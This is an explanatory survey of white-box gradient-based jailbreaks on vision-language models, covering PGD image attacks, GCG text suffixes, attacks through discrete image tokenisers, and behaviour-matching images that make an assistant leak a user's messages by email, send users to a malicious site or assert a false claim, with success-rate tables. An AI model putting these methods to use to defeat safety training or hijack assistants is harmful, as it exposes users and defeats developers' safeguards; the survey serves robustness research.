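# White-box jailbreak attacks on vision-language models: target-specific, universal and hybrid

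## What is a vision-language model, and what can someone who holds its weights do to it?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, transcribe scanned forms, read charts and operate software from screenshots. Developers train these models to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output that this safety training is meant to prevent. People wrote the first well-known jailbreaks by hand, using role-play and invented excuses.

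In a white-box attack, the attacker holds the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and can therefore calculate how a small change to each pixel or word would alter the answer. These sensitivities form the gradient, which a program can follow in small steps to find an image that makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers began to publish such attacks on VLMs in 2023, mostly against LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two small open models now long out of date.

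### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA is still the easiest VLM to follow from end to end. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave it a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a van and asked what was unusual about the picture.

The photograph enters as a grid of pixels. A vision encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of numerical vectors, divides the grid into patches and produces a vector for each. LLaVA borrows its encoder from CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. Next comes the projector, which converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language model uses for words. In LLaVA the projector is a single matrix W, and the conversion is one multiplication, H = W · Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H the converted ones. After that the language model handles picture and text in the same way.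 In Qwen2.5-VL, a later model with the same layout, the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and its embedding is the vector that stands for it.)

The language model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole answer made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on is therefore a product:

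p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × p(x₃ | image, question, x₁, x₂) × …

The image appears in every factor, so changing the pixels changes the probability of every word in the reply. Each factor also includes the earlier words, so the opening of a reply is especially important. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue it unaided. Every step from pixels to probabilities is ordinary arithmetic that an attacker can differentiate.

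Most of this layout remains in current models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the same three modules, with a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters in most versions and a language model of up to 235 billion. The projector is a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one token. Features from three depths of the encoder also go directly into the first three layers of the language model. Google dropped the encoder from the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. That model and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling project raw pixel patches directly into the language model's token space, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026).

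These changes are relevant to how far the older attack results still apply. *FusionAudit* (2026) sorts VLMs by how early image and text mix. In the LLaVA design, the projector is a bottleneck between the encoder and the language model. Deeper mixing removes this bottleneck and changes the path that gradients take. It is difficult to isolate whether this makes a model easier or harder to attack, because models that differ in degree of mixing also differ in family, size and training data. But a white-box attack needs only a differentiable path from pixels to answer, which all of these designs still have.

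### Which parts learn

Developers usually build a VLM from an encoder and a language model that have already been trained, and teach the two to work together. Liu and colleagues first froze both and trained only the projector, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. They then kept the encoder frozen and trained the projector and language model together on 158,000 example exchanges about images. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) still describes this two-stage procedure as typical.

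Developers differ, though, on whether to train the encoder. The Qwen team first trained only the projector, then trained all the weights together for about a trillion tokens. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes updating all the weights in the later stage as the general recipe. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Google kept the encoder frozen during pre-training. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that experiments comparing freezing with unfreezing have given mixed results.

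Freezing an encoder does not protect it from attack. It only means that training leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. The attacker changes the input, not the weights, and gradients pass back to the pixels through a frozen encoder just as well as through a trained one. If anything, freezing helps attackers, because the same public encoder then sits unaltered inside many products. *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences across large AI models, describes attacks that exploit this reuse of CLIP's encoder against VLMs whose other parts are secret.

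### Where refusals come from

After pre-training alone, a language model has no particular habit of refusing requests. It continues text in the style of the internet, including its profanity and prejudice, and often fails to follow instructions. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) summarises the two main techniques developers use to change this. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to imitate people's preferences between answers, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The resulting model declines harmful requests to the extent that the examples and preferences favour declining them.

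Both techniques write the refusals into the weights, while other safeguards sit outside them. A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, and LLaVA's input format reserves a slot for one. Filters are separate programs that inspect a request before the model receives it, or a reply before the user does. Ma and colleagues describe one, MLLM-Protector, that combines a small detector of harmful replies with a component that rewrites those replies. Someone who runs a downloaded model can write their own system prompt and leave out the filters. A white-box attack on a bare model therefore mostly tests the refusals in the weights, and success there doesn't imply success against a company's full service.

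Those refusals come mostly from text, in large part because of the order in which the models are built. Liu and colleagues built LLaVA by adding image input to Vicuna, a language model that had already learned to chat. They used 158,000 training examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote these from captions and object coordinates, without access to the pictures. The examples were meant to teach the model to talk about what is in an image, and none of the three categories was meant to teach it when to refuse.

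*A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) identifies two consequences of building VLMs this way. First, a frozen encoder never acquires any defences. Second, the language model can lose some of its earlier safety training while it learns to use images, and the loss grows with the share of its parameters that the developers update. The second consequence seems more important, because unfreezing the encoder wouldn't make it safer unless the training data covered safety, and the Qwen team's joint training data consist of things like captioned images, documents, science problems and video.

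*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) likewise describes safety training as commonly strongest for text. ECSO, one of the defences that Ma and colleagues list, supports this claim indirectly. It converts an unsafe image into a written description so that the refusals the language model learned from text can take effect. This would help little if the model refused unsafe images as reliably as unsafe text.

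### Who attacks, and with what access

The word "jailbreak" originally meant exploiting flaws in a locked-down iPhone to install software that Apple had not authorised. Qi and colleagues use it for inputs that get round a language model's guardrails. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful jailbreaks. Equal ASRs from different papers may not be comparable, because the judges differ. Carlini and colleagues used a fairly crude one, which checked whether the output contained a word from a list. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, read the replies to 100 test requests by hand and asked whether the model had made a reasonable effort to comply.

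Ye and colleagues define white-box access as knowledge of the model's parameters, architecture and gradients as well as its inputs and outputs. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, as any customer of a commercial chatbot does. Definitions of gray-box access, which falls between the two, differ. For Ye and colleagues it means something like knowing the architecture without the full weights, while Jain and colleagues also count an attacker who has the vision encoder but not the language model. This last case is realistic because developers often reuse public encoders.

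White-box attacks matter even though the leading commercial models keep their weights secret, partly because many capable VLMs are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Gemma 4 12B and Inkling are recent examples. An attack on such a model also threatens every product that runs it.

The other part concerns measurement. When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may just be weak. Carlini and colleagues tested two existing methods that search for adversarial text to make language models produce toxic phrases. The better method succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-2, an old model without safety training, and in at most 8% on Vicuna. But the methods also failed on test cases where the researchers already knew, from brute-force search, that a working adversarial text existed. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that Vicuna is robust. Images allowed a much stronger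 test, because pixel values vary almost continuously and can be adjusted directly using gradients, and the researchers easily broke the VLMs they tried. Measuring how badly a model can behave, rather than how it behaves on average, requires the strongest search available, which generally means one that uses gradients.

White-box studies are nonetheless a minority. Of the 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 16 assume white-box access, 36 assume black-box access, and the rest are in between or mixed.

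The user can be the attacker or the victim. The word "jailbreak" suggests the first case, in which the user wants forbidden content, controls everything they submit, and doesn't care if the image looks like static. Carlini and colleagues distinguish this malicious user from a malicious third party, who plants data for an honest user's assistant to process. For example, an assistant that browses the web might load a doctored picture from a page and then send its user's private messages to a stranger. Security researchers usually call this kind of attack prompt injection.

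The third party works under tighter limits. The image may have to pass for an ordinary photograph, a requirement researchers model with a perturbation budget (ε), the most that any pixel value may change. Or the attacker may control only one region of the assistant's input image, such as an advertisement in a screenshot. Bailey and colleagues tested both limits. They optimised images for four purposes: to make the model output a fixed sentence, leak the user's conversation through an email command, assert a false claim, or override its safety training. They assumed that an outside attacker would carry out the first three attacks and the user would carry out the last. They considered images with no limits the most relevant case for that last attack.

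A malicious user who holds the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. An adversarial image is more useful against a copy the attacker can't modify, such as a hosted service built on the same open model or the assistant on somebody else's computer.

### Target-specific, universal and hybrid

The division of white-box jailbreaks into target-specific, universal and hybrid attacks comes from a survey by Ma and colleagues, published in February 2025 and last revised in April 2026. They distinguish the three kinds by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker combines, and suggest that each exploits a different aspect of a model's safety measures.

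A target-specific jailbreak is an attack optimised for one chosen output or behaviour. Ma and colleagues put *Image Hijacks*, by Bailey and colleagues, in this category, along with the image attacks of Carlini and colleagues. The label fits *Image Hijacks* only loosely, because just one of its four attacks is strictly a jailbreak, and Bailey and colleagues tested that one on harmful requests outside the set they had optimised it for.

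A universal jailbreak is one adversarial input that works across many harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tried to build an image that an attacker could put before any harmful instruction, including instructions not used to make it. Ma and colleagues list two methods from 2024 alongside it. The first, imgJP, produces images meant to work on several VLMs, and its developers tested it on five. The second, UMK ("universal master key"), optimises an image and text together, and its developers tested it only on MiniGPT-4.

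A hybrid jailbreak combines a gradient-optimised image with hand-designed or generated content. Ma and colleagues' survey gives only one example, HADES, also from 2024, which was tested on LLaVA and two commercial models, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision. Its classification is somewhat unclear, because the survey's summary table lists it as a hybrid method but the text discusses it in the paragraph on universal attacks.

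Jain and colleagues instead group attacks by the attacker's goal, which puts jailbreaks in one family and the hijacking of an assistant's instructions in another. They place *Image Hijacks* in the second. They divide jailbreaks into attacks through a single channel, attacks that combine channels, and universal triggers, which they contrast with "instance-specific" jailbreaks made for one case. UMK is a universal trigger in both surveys. Jain and colleagues discuss Qi and colleagues' image under combined channels but list it in a table under single ones.

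## How does a gradient turn an image or a text into an attack?

Image attacks and text attacks usually start from the same optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the words they want the model to produce, calculates how unlikely those words are, and changes the input until they become likely. This is fairly easy with pixels but much harder with text input.

### The objective

In symbols, the attacker looks for

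x* = argmin over x in B of Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x, qᵢ)

Here x is the part of the input that the attacker controls, either an image or a stretch of text, and B is the allowed set of every x the attacker may use. Each qᵢ is a request, and yᵢ is its target, the words the attacker wants in reply. The model gives that target the probability p(yᵢ | x, qᵢ). The sum Σᵢ runs over all pairs of request and target, so an attack on a single request has one term. This sum is the loss, and "argmin" picks the x in B that makes it smallest.

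Taking −log turns a probability into a penalty. A certain target costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. It also splits the loss up by word, because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

−log p(y | x, q) = −log p(y₁ | x, q) − log p(y₂ | x, q, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, q, y₁, y₂) − …

Each term is the cross-entropy for one token. Suppose a target has four tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Their cross-entropies are about 4.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and the model would produce the whole target about 0.4% of the time. The first token, where a reply turns towards agreement or refusal, accounts for most of the loss. If the attacker raises its probability to 0.5, the probability of the whole target rises to about 20%.

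Every term takes the earlier target tokens as given, whether or not the model would have produced them, so a single run of the model gives all the terms. As Carlini and colleagues explain, scoring a finished reply for harmfulness would mean running the model once per token to generate the reply, then tracing derivatives back through all those runs. A fixed target also lets the attacker avoid choosing the next token, the one step of text generation that has no useful derivative.

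The loss measures the probability of particular words, not harm, so the choice of words matters. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) target an affirmative opening, the first words of an answer that agrees to a request, and let the model write the rest. They give two reasons for not targeting a complete harmful answer. A request has many possible answers, some more likely than the one the attacker wrote, and a complete answer fits only one request. Their openings also restate the request, because otherwise the search might find a text that makes the model agree to something else, such as telling a joke.

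Restating the request in the target also matters for images. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Chameleon, a Meta model that handles images and text as one stream of tokens. Their images worked for 14 to 19% of harmful requests when the target was a single agreeing word, and for 70 to 71% when it was an opening that also restated the request. Adding a term to lower the probability of refusals didn't help.

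### Following the gradient

When x is an image, every stage from the encoder to the final logarithm has a derivative. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole path is the product of these derivatives. A program can compute this product backwards from the loss, and one such backward pass gives the sensitivity of the loss to every pixel value.

A 224 × 224 pixel colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Someone without the weights could estimate the gradient by changing one value slightly at a time, but each step would take more than 150,000 runs of the model.

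Most image attacks then use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small update:

x ← Π_B( x − α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss L, with one entry for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The minus sign moves each pixel value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection Π_B then trims any value that has gone too far, so the image stays within the allowed set. A jailbreak uses a minus sign because it aims to make a chosen answer more likely. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a plus sign because its attack aims to make an image classifier's correct answer less likely.

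Discarding the size of each gradient entry makes sense because the usual limit applies to each pixel value separately, so a large change to one value doesn't reduce the change allowed to another. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the best attack would change every pixel value by the full amount allowed, even those that barely affect the loss.

In a bounded attack, the search starts from an ordinary picture x₀ and can change each value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. The set of allowed images, B, contains every valid image within that limit. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 allows a change of up to 16 levels. In an unconstrained attack, B contains every valid image, so the search can start from random noise and the result need not show anything recognizable.

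Qi and colleagues built universal images for MiniGPT-4 at several budgets. They paired each image with text prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations, and an automated classifier scored the outputs. With an ordinary photograph, 34.8% of outputs were toxic in at least one respect. With the attack images, the share rose to 53.6% at a budget of 16/255, 59.4% at 32/255 and 67.2% at 64/255, and was 66.0% with no limit. The tightest budget thus produced more than half of the largest increase, and going beyond 64/255 gained nothing. A budget mainly determines whether a person would notice the attack, and limits the attack's strength much less than one might expect.

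### Why small changes add up

A toy model shows how changes this small can have a large effect. Suppose the probability that a model refuses is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), where the margin is a single number. At a margin of 5, the model refuses 99.3% of the time. Suppose also that the margin is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and that the average size of a weight is 0.001.

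If the attacker changes one typical value by 16/255, the margin moves by about 0.00006, which is nothing. But the gradient shows which direction lowers the margin for every value. If the attacker moves them all by 16/255, each in its own harmful direction, the effects add up:

16/255 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 9.4

The margin falls from 5 to about −4.4, and the probability of refusal falls to about 1.2%. Half the budget would bring that probability close to 50%.

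Random noise of the same strength barely moves the margin, because about half of the changes raise it and half lower it, and they nearly cancel. If all the weights are the same size, noise typically moves the margin by about 0.02, roughly 400 times less than the attack, and the model still refuses 99.3% of the time. This is why a grainy photograph doesn't jailbreak a model by accident, and why testing a model on noisy images reveals little about how it handles adversarial ones.

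Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In a linear model, the shift equals the budget times the average weight times the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image while the change to each pixel stays the same. They demonstrated this on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, which misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of adversarial ones. The attack used a budget of 0.25, four times the one in the toy example, but each image had fewer than a thousand pixels over which the shift could add up.

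Real models aren't linear. Goodfellow and colleagues thought neural networks were close enough to linear for the same explanation to hold, and their attack took one large step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption by tracing how networks behave along a line between an ordinary input and its adversarial version. It found substantial non-linearity even over small distances, and more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The figure of 9.4 is therefore an illustration and not an estimate for any VLM. Because the gradient is only accurate near the current image, PGD takes small steps and recalculates it after each one.

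Such a search could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues checked this on small image classifiers by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture. The runs ended at images that were far apart, yet their final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence doesn't cover VLMs, which are far larger, but it suggests that a vulnerable picture has many adversarial versions around it, so removing one of them would achieve little.

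### Why text is harder

The same loss applies when x is text, and the attacker can still compute a gradient, which gives a direction in which to move each token's vector. But the attacker can't move a vector slightly, because almost every point between the vectors for two words corresponds to no word. The nearest real word may lie in quite a different direction from the one the gradient gives.

Text also offers fewer options than images. Qi and colleagues calculate that a 224-by-224 image has about 10^362,507 possible versions. In MiniGPT-4 that image takes up 32 tokens, and 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only about 10^128 combinations. Both sets are far too large to search exhaustively, so the bigger advantage of images is probably that neighbouring images have similar losses.

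The two text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tried on Vicuna in 2023, ARCA and GBDA, succeeded in only 0 to 8% of cases, even when they could change up to 30 tokens. Safety training was only part of the reason. On LLaMA, which had no safety training, ARCA's success rate fell from 61% to 2% when the adversarial text came before the user's question instead of after it. In a chat application, the attacker never controls the last words before the reply, because the software inserts a marker that opens the model's turn. Earlier tests of ARCA had let the attacker write right up to the reply, which is much easier.

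Carlini and colleagues showed this weakness by testing two text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on GPT-2 with problems known to have solutions. ARCA solved 11% of them, and only 31% when it could use ten times as much text as the known solution needed. GBDA solved 3% and 10%, respectively. Since images could already make the language model produce harmful output, they conjectured that a better search would find text that did the same.

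Zou and colleagues published such a search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the same year. GCG looks for a suffix, a short string of tokens added after the request. It uses the gradient to estimate, for every position in the suffix and every token in the vocabulary, how much a swap would lower the loss. These estimates are rough, so GCG uses them only to rank the swaps. It samples single swaps from the best-ranked ones, runs the model on each, and keeps the swap with the lowest true loss. Then it repeats the process from the new suffix.

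The gradient only ranks candidates here, so an approximation can replace it. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a variant that predicts the gradient from the model's internal values during an ordinary forward pass, which removes the need for a backward pass. The ranking may be a little worse, but the attack still tests each candidate by running the model on it.

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three older methods on 100 strings that the model had to reproduce word for word and 100 harmful requests, for which any real attempt to comply counted as success. The figures are success rates.

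| Method | Vicuna-7B, exact string | Vicuna-7B, request | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

GBDA did about as badly here as it had for Carlini and colleagues, so an easier test doesn't explain the jump. The earlier attacks failed because their searches were weak, not because Vicuna was robust. AutoPrompt and GCG are almost the same algorithm, except that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tries swaps only there, while GCG considers swaps at every position. That change raised success at eliciting exact strings from Llama-2 from 3% to 57%.

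### Is an image really a better attack than a text?

Qi and colleagues compared image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4. The text attack used 32 tokens, as many as an image occupies in that model, and minimised the same loss on the same target sentences. It took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss, even compared with an image attack limited to a budget of 16/255. It was also less effective as a jailbreak. On requests about violence and crime, the model complied 24% of the time with the adversarial text, compared with 50% with a harmless photograph and no attack.

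This is good evidence that images were the easier route in 2023. But Qi and colleagues searched for text with AutoPrompt's algorithm, which GCG soon outperformed. Their target was a set of exact sentences, and Zou and colleagues tested both algorithms on a similar task, making a model produce exact strings. On Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4, GCG succeeded more than three times as often as AutoPrompt. So at least part of the gap between images and text probably came from the search method rather than from anything permanent about text. Qi and colleagues noted that they had no theoretical guarantee and that better text search might narrow the gap.

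Text search has since improved a lot. *Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 descendants of GCG and describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote new ones. The agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, received 33 existing methods and their results. They repeatedly proposed an algorithm, tested it with a fixed amount of compute and tried to improve on it.

One of the targets was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best existing method got 48% of 40 harmful queries past it, and the best agent-written method got 80%. Another target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best existing method, after automatic tuning, succeeded 82% of the time against it, and an agent-written algorithm succeeded 100% of the time. The agents had developed that algorithm on three smaller, unrelated models, using random tokens as the target text.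 The algorithm also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, but each adversarial suffix still had to be optimised with that model's gradients.

The agents mostly combined and tuned published ideas, so researchers could evidently have built much stronger attacks from the methods they already had. One of the most successful combinations builds on an approach that, like GBDA, replaces the choice of a word with a continuous mixture of words and then gradually forces the mixture towards single words. GBDA's poor results in 2023 had made this approach seem not worth pursuing.

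Search methods are also getting better at producing readable text. GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, which a filter can detect because a language model assigns them a low probability. Forcing the search to produce natural sentences used to make it fail or change the meaning of the request. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to guide the search towards fluent wording that keeps the original request intact. The method doesn't need direct access to the target's gradients. An attacker can also optimise the image and text together.

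### When images become discrete tokens too

The explanation so far applies to models such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, in which pictures reach the language model as continuous vectors. In Chameleon, by contrast, a separate network turns the picture into 1,024 vectors, and a quantiser replaces each one with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. The language model receives only the numbers of those entries, just as it receives numbers for words.

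The quantiser stops the gradient from reaching the pixels. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) describes it as piecewise constant. A small change to the pixels usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the output doesn't change and the derivative is zero. If the change moves the vector across a boundary, the output jumps to a different entry. PGD therefore has no useful gradient, although adversarial images may still exist.

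Security researchers had already met this problem in image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) shows that an attacker can run the model normally in the forward pass and, in the backward pass, replace the operation that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. The resulting gradient is inexact, but over many steps it is good enough to find an adversarial image.

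Rando and colleagues applied this idea to Chameleon. They trained a small network as a smooth approximation of the quantiser and sent the gradient through it. One version of this stand-in predicts which codebook entry the quantiser would choose, and another predicts the vector that the language model would receive. With the stand-in in place, the images jailbroke the model on 71% of requests using the first version and 70% using the second. GCG succeeded on 64% and used well over twice as much computation per successful attack, even though it optimised only 20 tokens, compared with 1,024 for the image.

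On the unmodified model, text was the stronger attack. The image attack's 71% and 70% apply only to the model with a stand-in for the real quantiser. When Rando and colleagues put the quantiser back, success fell to 47.5% for the first stand-in and to zero for the second. GCG changes only text, so its 64% doesn't depend on the stand-in. The image attack was also fragile. Its success with the real quantiser ranged from 0 to 47.5%, depending on one setting of the first stand-in.

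The second version probably failed because it lets the search use vectors that match no codebook entry, and the real quantiser would never pass these on. A gradient search over text has much the same problem when it lands on a vector between two words.

Later results suggest that discrete tokens alone offer little protection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked UniTok-MLLM, which combines a discrete image tokeniser with Llama 2. Their attacks keep the quantiser in the forward pass and skip it only when calculating the gradient. Across three sets of questions about images, the model's average accuracy fell from 66.9% to 10.0% at a budget of 2/255 and to 6.4% at 4/255, which are far smaller budgets than most jailbreak studies use. This shows that an attacker can still obtain useful gradients despite quantisation. The accuracy figures don't translate into jailbreak rates, however, because making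 a model answer wrongly is easier than making it comply with a harmful request.

The attacker may not need the language model. In another attack, Bhagwatkar and colleagues worked only on the tokeniser's vectors before quantisation, pushing them towards those of a different picture. UniTok-MLLM then captioned the image as if it were the other picture. Success depends on where the vectors end up rather than on how many tokens change, since in tests on a related family of models, even failed attacks changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens.

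Some researchers nevertheless propose quantisation as a defence. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Q-MLLM*, added codebooks to a LLaVA-style model. The modified model resisted every attempt with the imgJP attack, compared with 26 to 59% for LLaVA-1.5, and 97.5% of attempts with Qi and colleagues' attack, compared with 50%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this resistance largely to the blocked gradient, a kind of protection that proved unreliable in the 2018 work on classifiers. Their training procedure has to send gradients through the codebooks, using an approximation that an attacker could also use.

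## How can an image force one chosen output?

In a target-specific attack, the attacker chooses in advance what the model should do. In the simplest case, the attacker picks a sentence and optimises an image until the model replies with it. The target can also be a fixed behaviour, such as copying the user's message into an email, so that the exact output varies with the message. Ye and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which aim at a predefined output, from jailbreaks, which aim at any output the model should withhold. By that standard, forcing a model to recommend a particular phone isn't a jailbreak, although the gradient search is the same.

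### Forcing a toxic phrase

Carlini and colleagues attacked LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4, and LLaMA-Adapter, another small open model from 2023. For each test, they paired the opening of an ordinary conversation with a toxic phrase from an existing collection. Starting from an image of random static, they used PGD with practically no limit on the pixel changes to make the model begin its reply with the phrase. They counted a reply as toxic if the chosen words appeared anywhere in it.

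Every attack succeeded on all four models. The researchers also measured how much each image had changed from its starting point, using L2 distortion, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The average was 3.91 for LLaMA-Adapter, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 0.86 for LLaVA. In a 224 × 224 image with values from 0 to 1, a distortion of 0.86 spread evenly would change each value by about half a step on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file, and a distortion of 3.91 by about two and a half steps.

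These averages differ only by a factor of about three to five, although Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others. Because every search began from random noise, the distortions don't show how noticeable such an attack would be in a photograph.

The test for success was lenient. In the text experiments, Vicuna once swore at the user and then explained that it was joking, which counted as a success. But Carlini and colleagues also tried some open-ended requests. When asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, the model normally wrote a polite one, but with an adversarial image it wrote a string of insults. An adversarial image also got it to try to explain how to get away with murder, which it normally declined to do. The advice was poor, which they attributed to the model's limited ability.

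### Does this show that safety training fails?

Carlini and colleagues cared more about the worst case than about any real attacker. If refusals are supposed to hold whatever the user submits, a single input that defeats them is a counterexample. Each successful attack proves that some input vectors make the language model produce harmful text. They add that some alignment researchers expect very advanced models to pose an existential risk, in which case even one such failure could be devastating.

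The argument is sound for the four models tested, but these had little safety training, so breaking them reveals little about safety training. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), LLaVA complied with 43% of harmful requests even with unaltered images.

They then repeated the test on models that refuse more requests, using an attack called VMA. Without an attack, Qwen2-VL complied with 1.7% of the requests, and Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL with 0.6% each. With a perturbation budget of only 4/255, compliance rose to 99.2% for Qwen2-VL, 99.8% for Phi-3 and 88.1% for DeepSeek-VL. So the result doesn't depend on using a model that rarely refuses.

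It's less clear that the attack works by breaking safety training. VMA can also make the same models recite the name of a conference, and at a budget of 4/255 it made them refuse harmless questions 88 to 97% of the time. An attack that produces refusals about as easily as it removes them is controlling the output, whatever the model would otherwise have said, rather than exploiting a gap in the refusals. The underlying problem is that images can control these models at all, and safety training adds little resistance, so more refusal examples of the usual kind probably wouldn't help much.

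### Matching a behaviour

Bailey and colleagues wanted an image that controls the model whatever the user types. For each user message q, a function b gives the output the attacker wants. They summed the usual loss over a large set of messages, with b(q) as the target for each, and called this behaviour matching. They used a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which had gone through RLHF.

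For the fixed-sentence attack, b(q) is always the same sentence, which sends the user to a malicious website. For the leak attack, b(q) is an email command containing the user's message. Bailey and colleagues optimised both attacks on a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions and tested them on 1,000 others. To succeed, the first attack had to produce the exact sentence, and the second had to produce a valid command containing the user's full message.

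For the jailbreak, the ideal b(q) would be the answer the language model gave before its safety training. An attacker may not have that earlier version, so Bailey and colleagues used affirmative openings instead.

The fourth behaviour was a false belief, that the Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome. Because writing thousands of suitable answers by hand would be difficult, the researchers put an instruction stating the falsehood before each message and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its next tokens. They then optimised an image to reproduce those probabilities without the instruction. The probabilities are more informative than the words alone. For example, if the user asks for the capital of the United States, the instruction doesn't change the answer, but it may still shift the probabilities slightly.

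The success rates were as follows.

| Limit on the image | Fixed sentence | Leaked message | Jailbreak | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| ε = 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| ε = 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| ε = 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| ε = 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| ε = 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

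The first three attacks go from almost useless to mostly successful between 2/255 and 4/255. The false-belief attack needs far larger changes, and even the image with no limit did worse than the written instruction, which worked every time. But where that image worked, the model did more than repeat a sentence, for example naming the Tiber as the river beside the tower. The test had only 20 questions, so each counts for five percentage points.

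The jailbreak's success rate dropped to 64% with no limit on changes to the image, which looks odd because a larger allowed set can't make the best available image worse. Bailey and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the target. Late in the optimisation, the model would agree to the request, restate it and stop without fulfilling it. The loss was still low because the opening matched the target.

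Bailey and colleagues also tried attacks confined to a square patch. A fixed patch covering 7% of the image produced the sentence 95% of the time but leaked the message only 4% of the time. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the image to force the sentence reliably. These moving patches came to contain recognisable content, including words from the target sentence and a download arrow. They suspect that a moving patch can't exploit quirks of one location, so it has to use features that the model interprets the same way everywhere.

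### How text compared

As a baseline, Bailey and colleagues used GCG to find one 32-token suffix for all messages. The suffix forced the fixed sentence 13.5% of the time, never made the model leak a message, and jailbroke it on 82% of requests. They concluded that images were the stronger attack.

The jailbreak figures support this only in part. The suffix did better than the image with no limit and the image limited to 4/255, but worse than the three images with limits in between. The fixed-sentence figure also understates how well the text attack worked, because the test required an exact match and most of the replies contained the whole sentence followed by stray tokens.

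The adversarial text also used fewer input vectors than the image. Bailey and colleagues chose 32 tokens to match the number they thought an image occupies in LLaVA, but LLaVA's encoder divides a 224 × 224 image into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and produces one vector for each, eight times as many. The leak attack is the best evidence for their conclusion, since the replies often contained pieces of the email command but never a working one.

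### Many questions, one target

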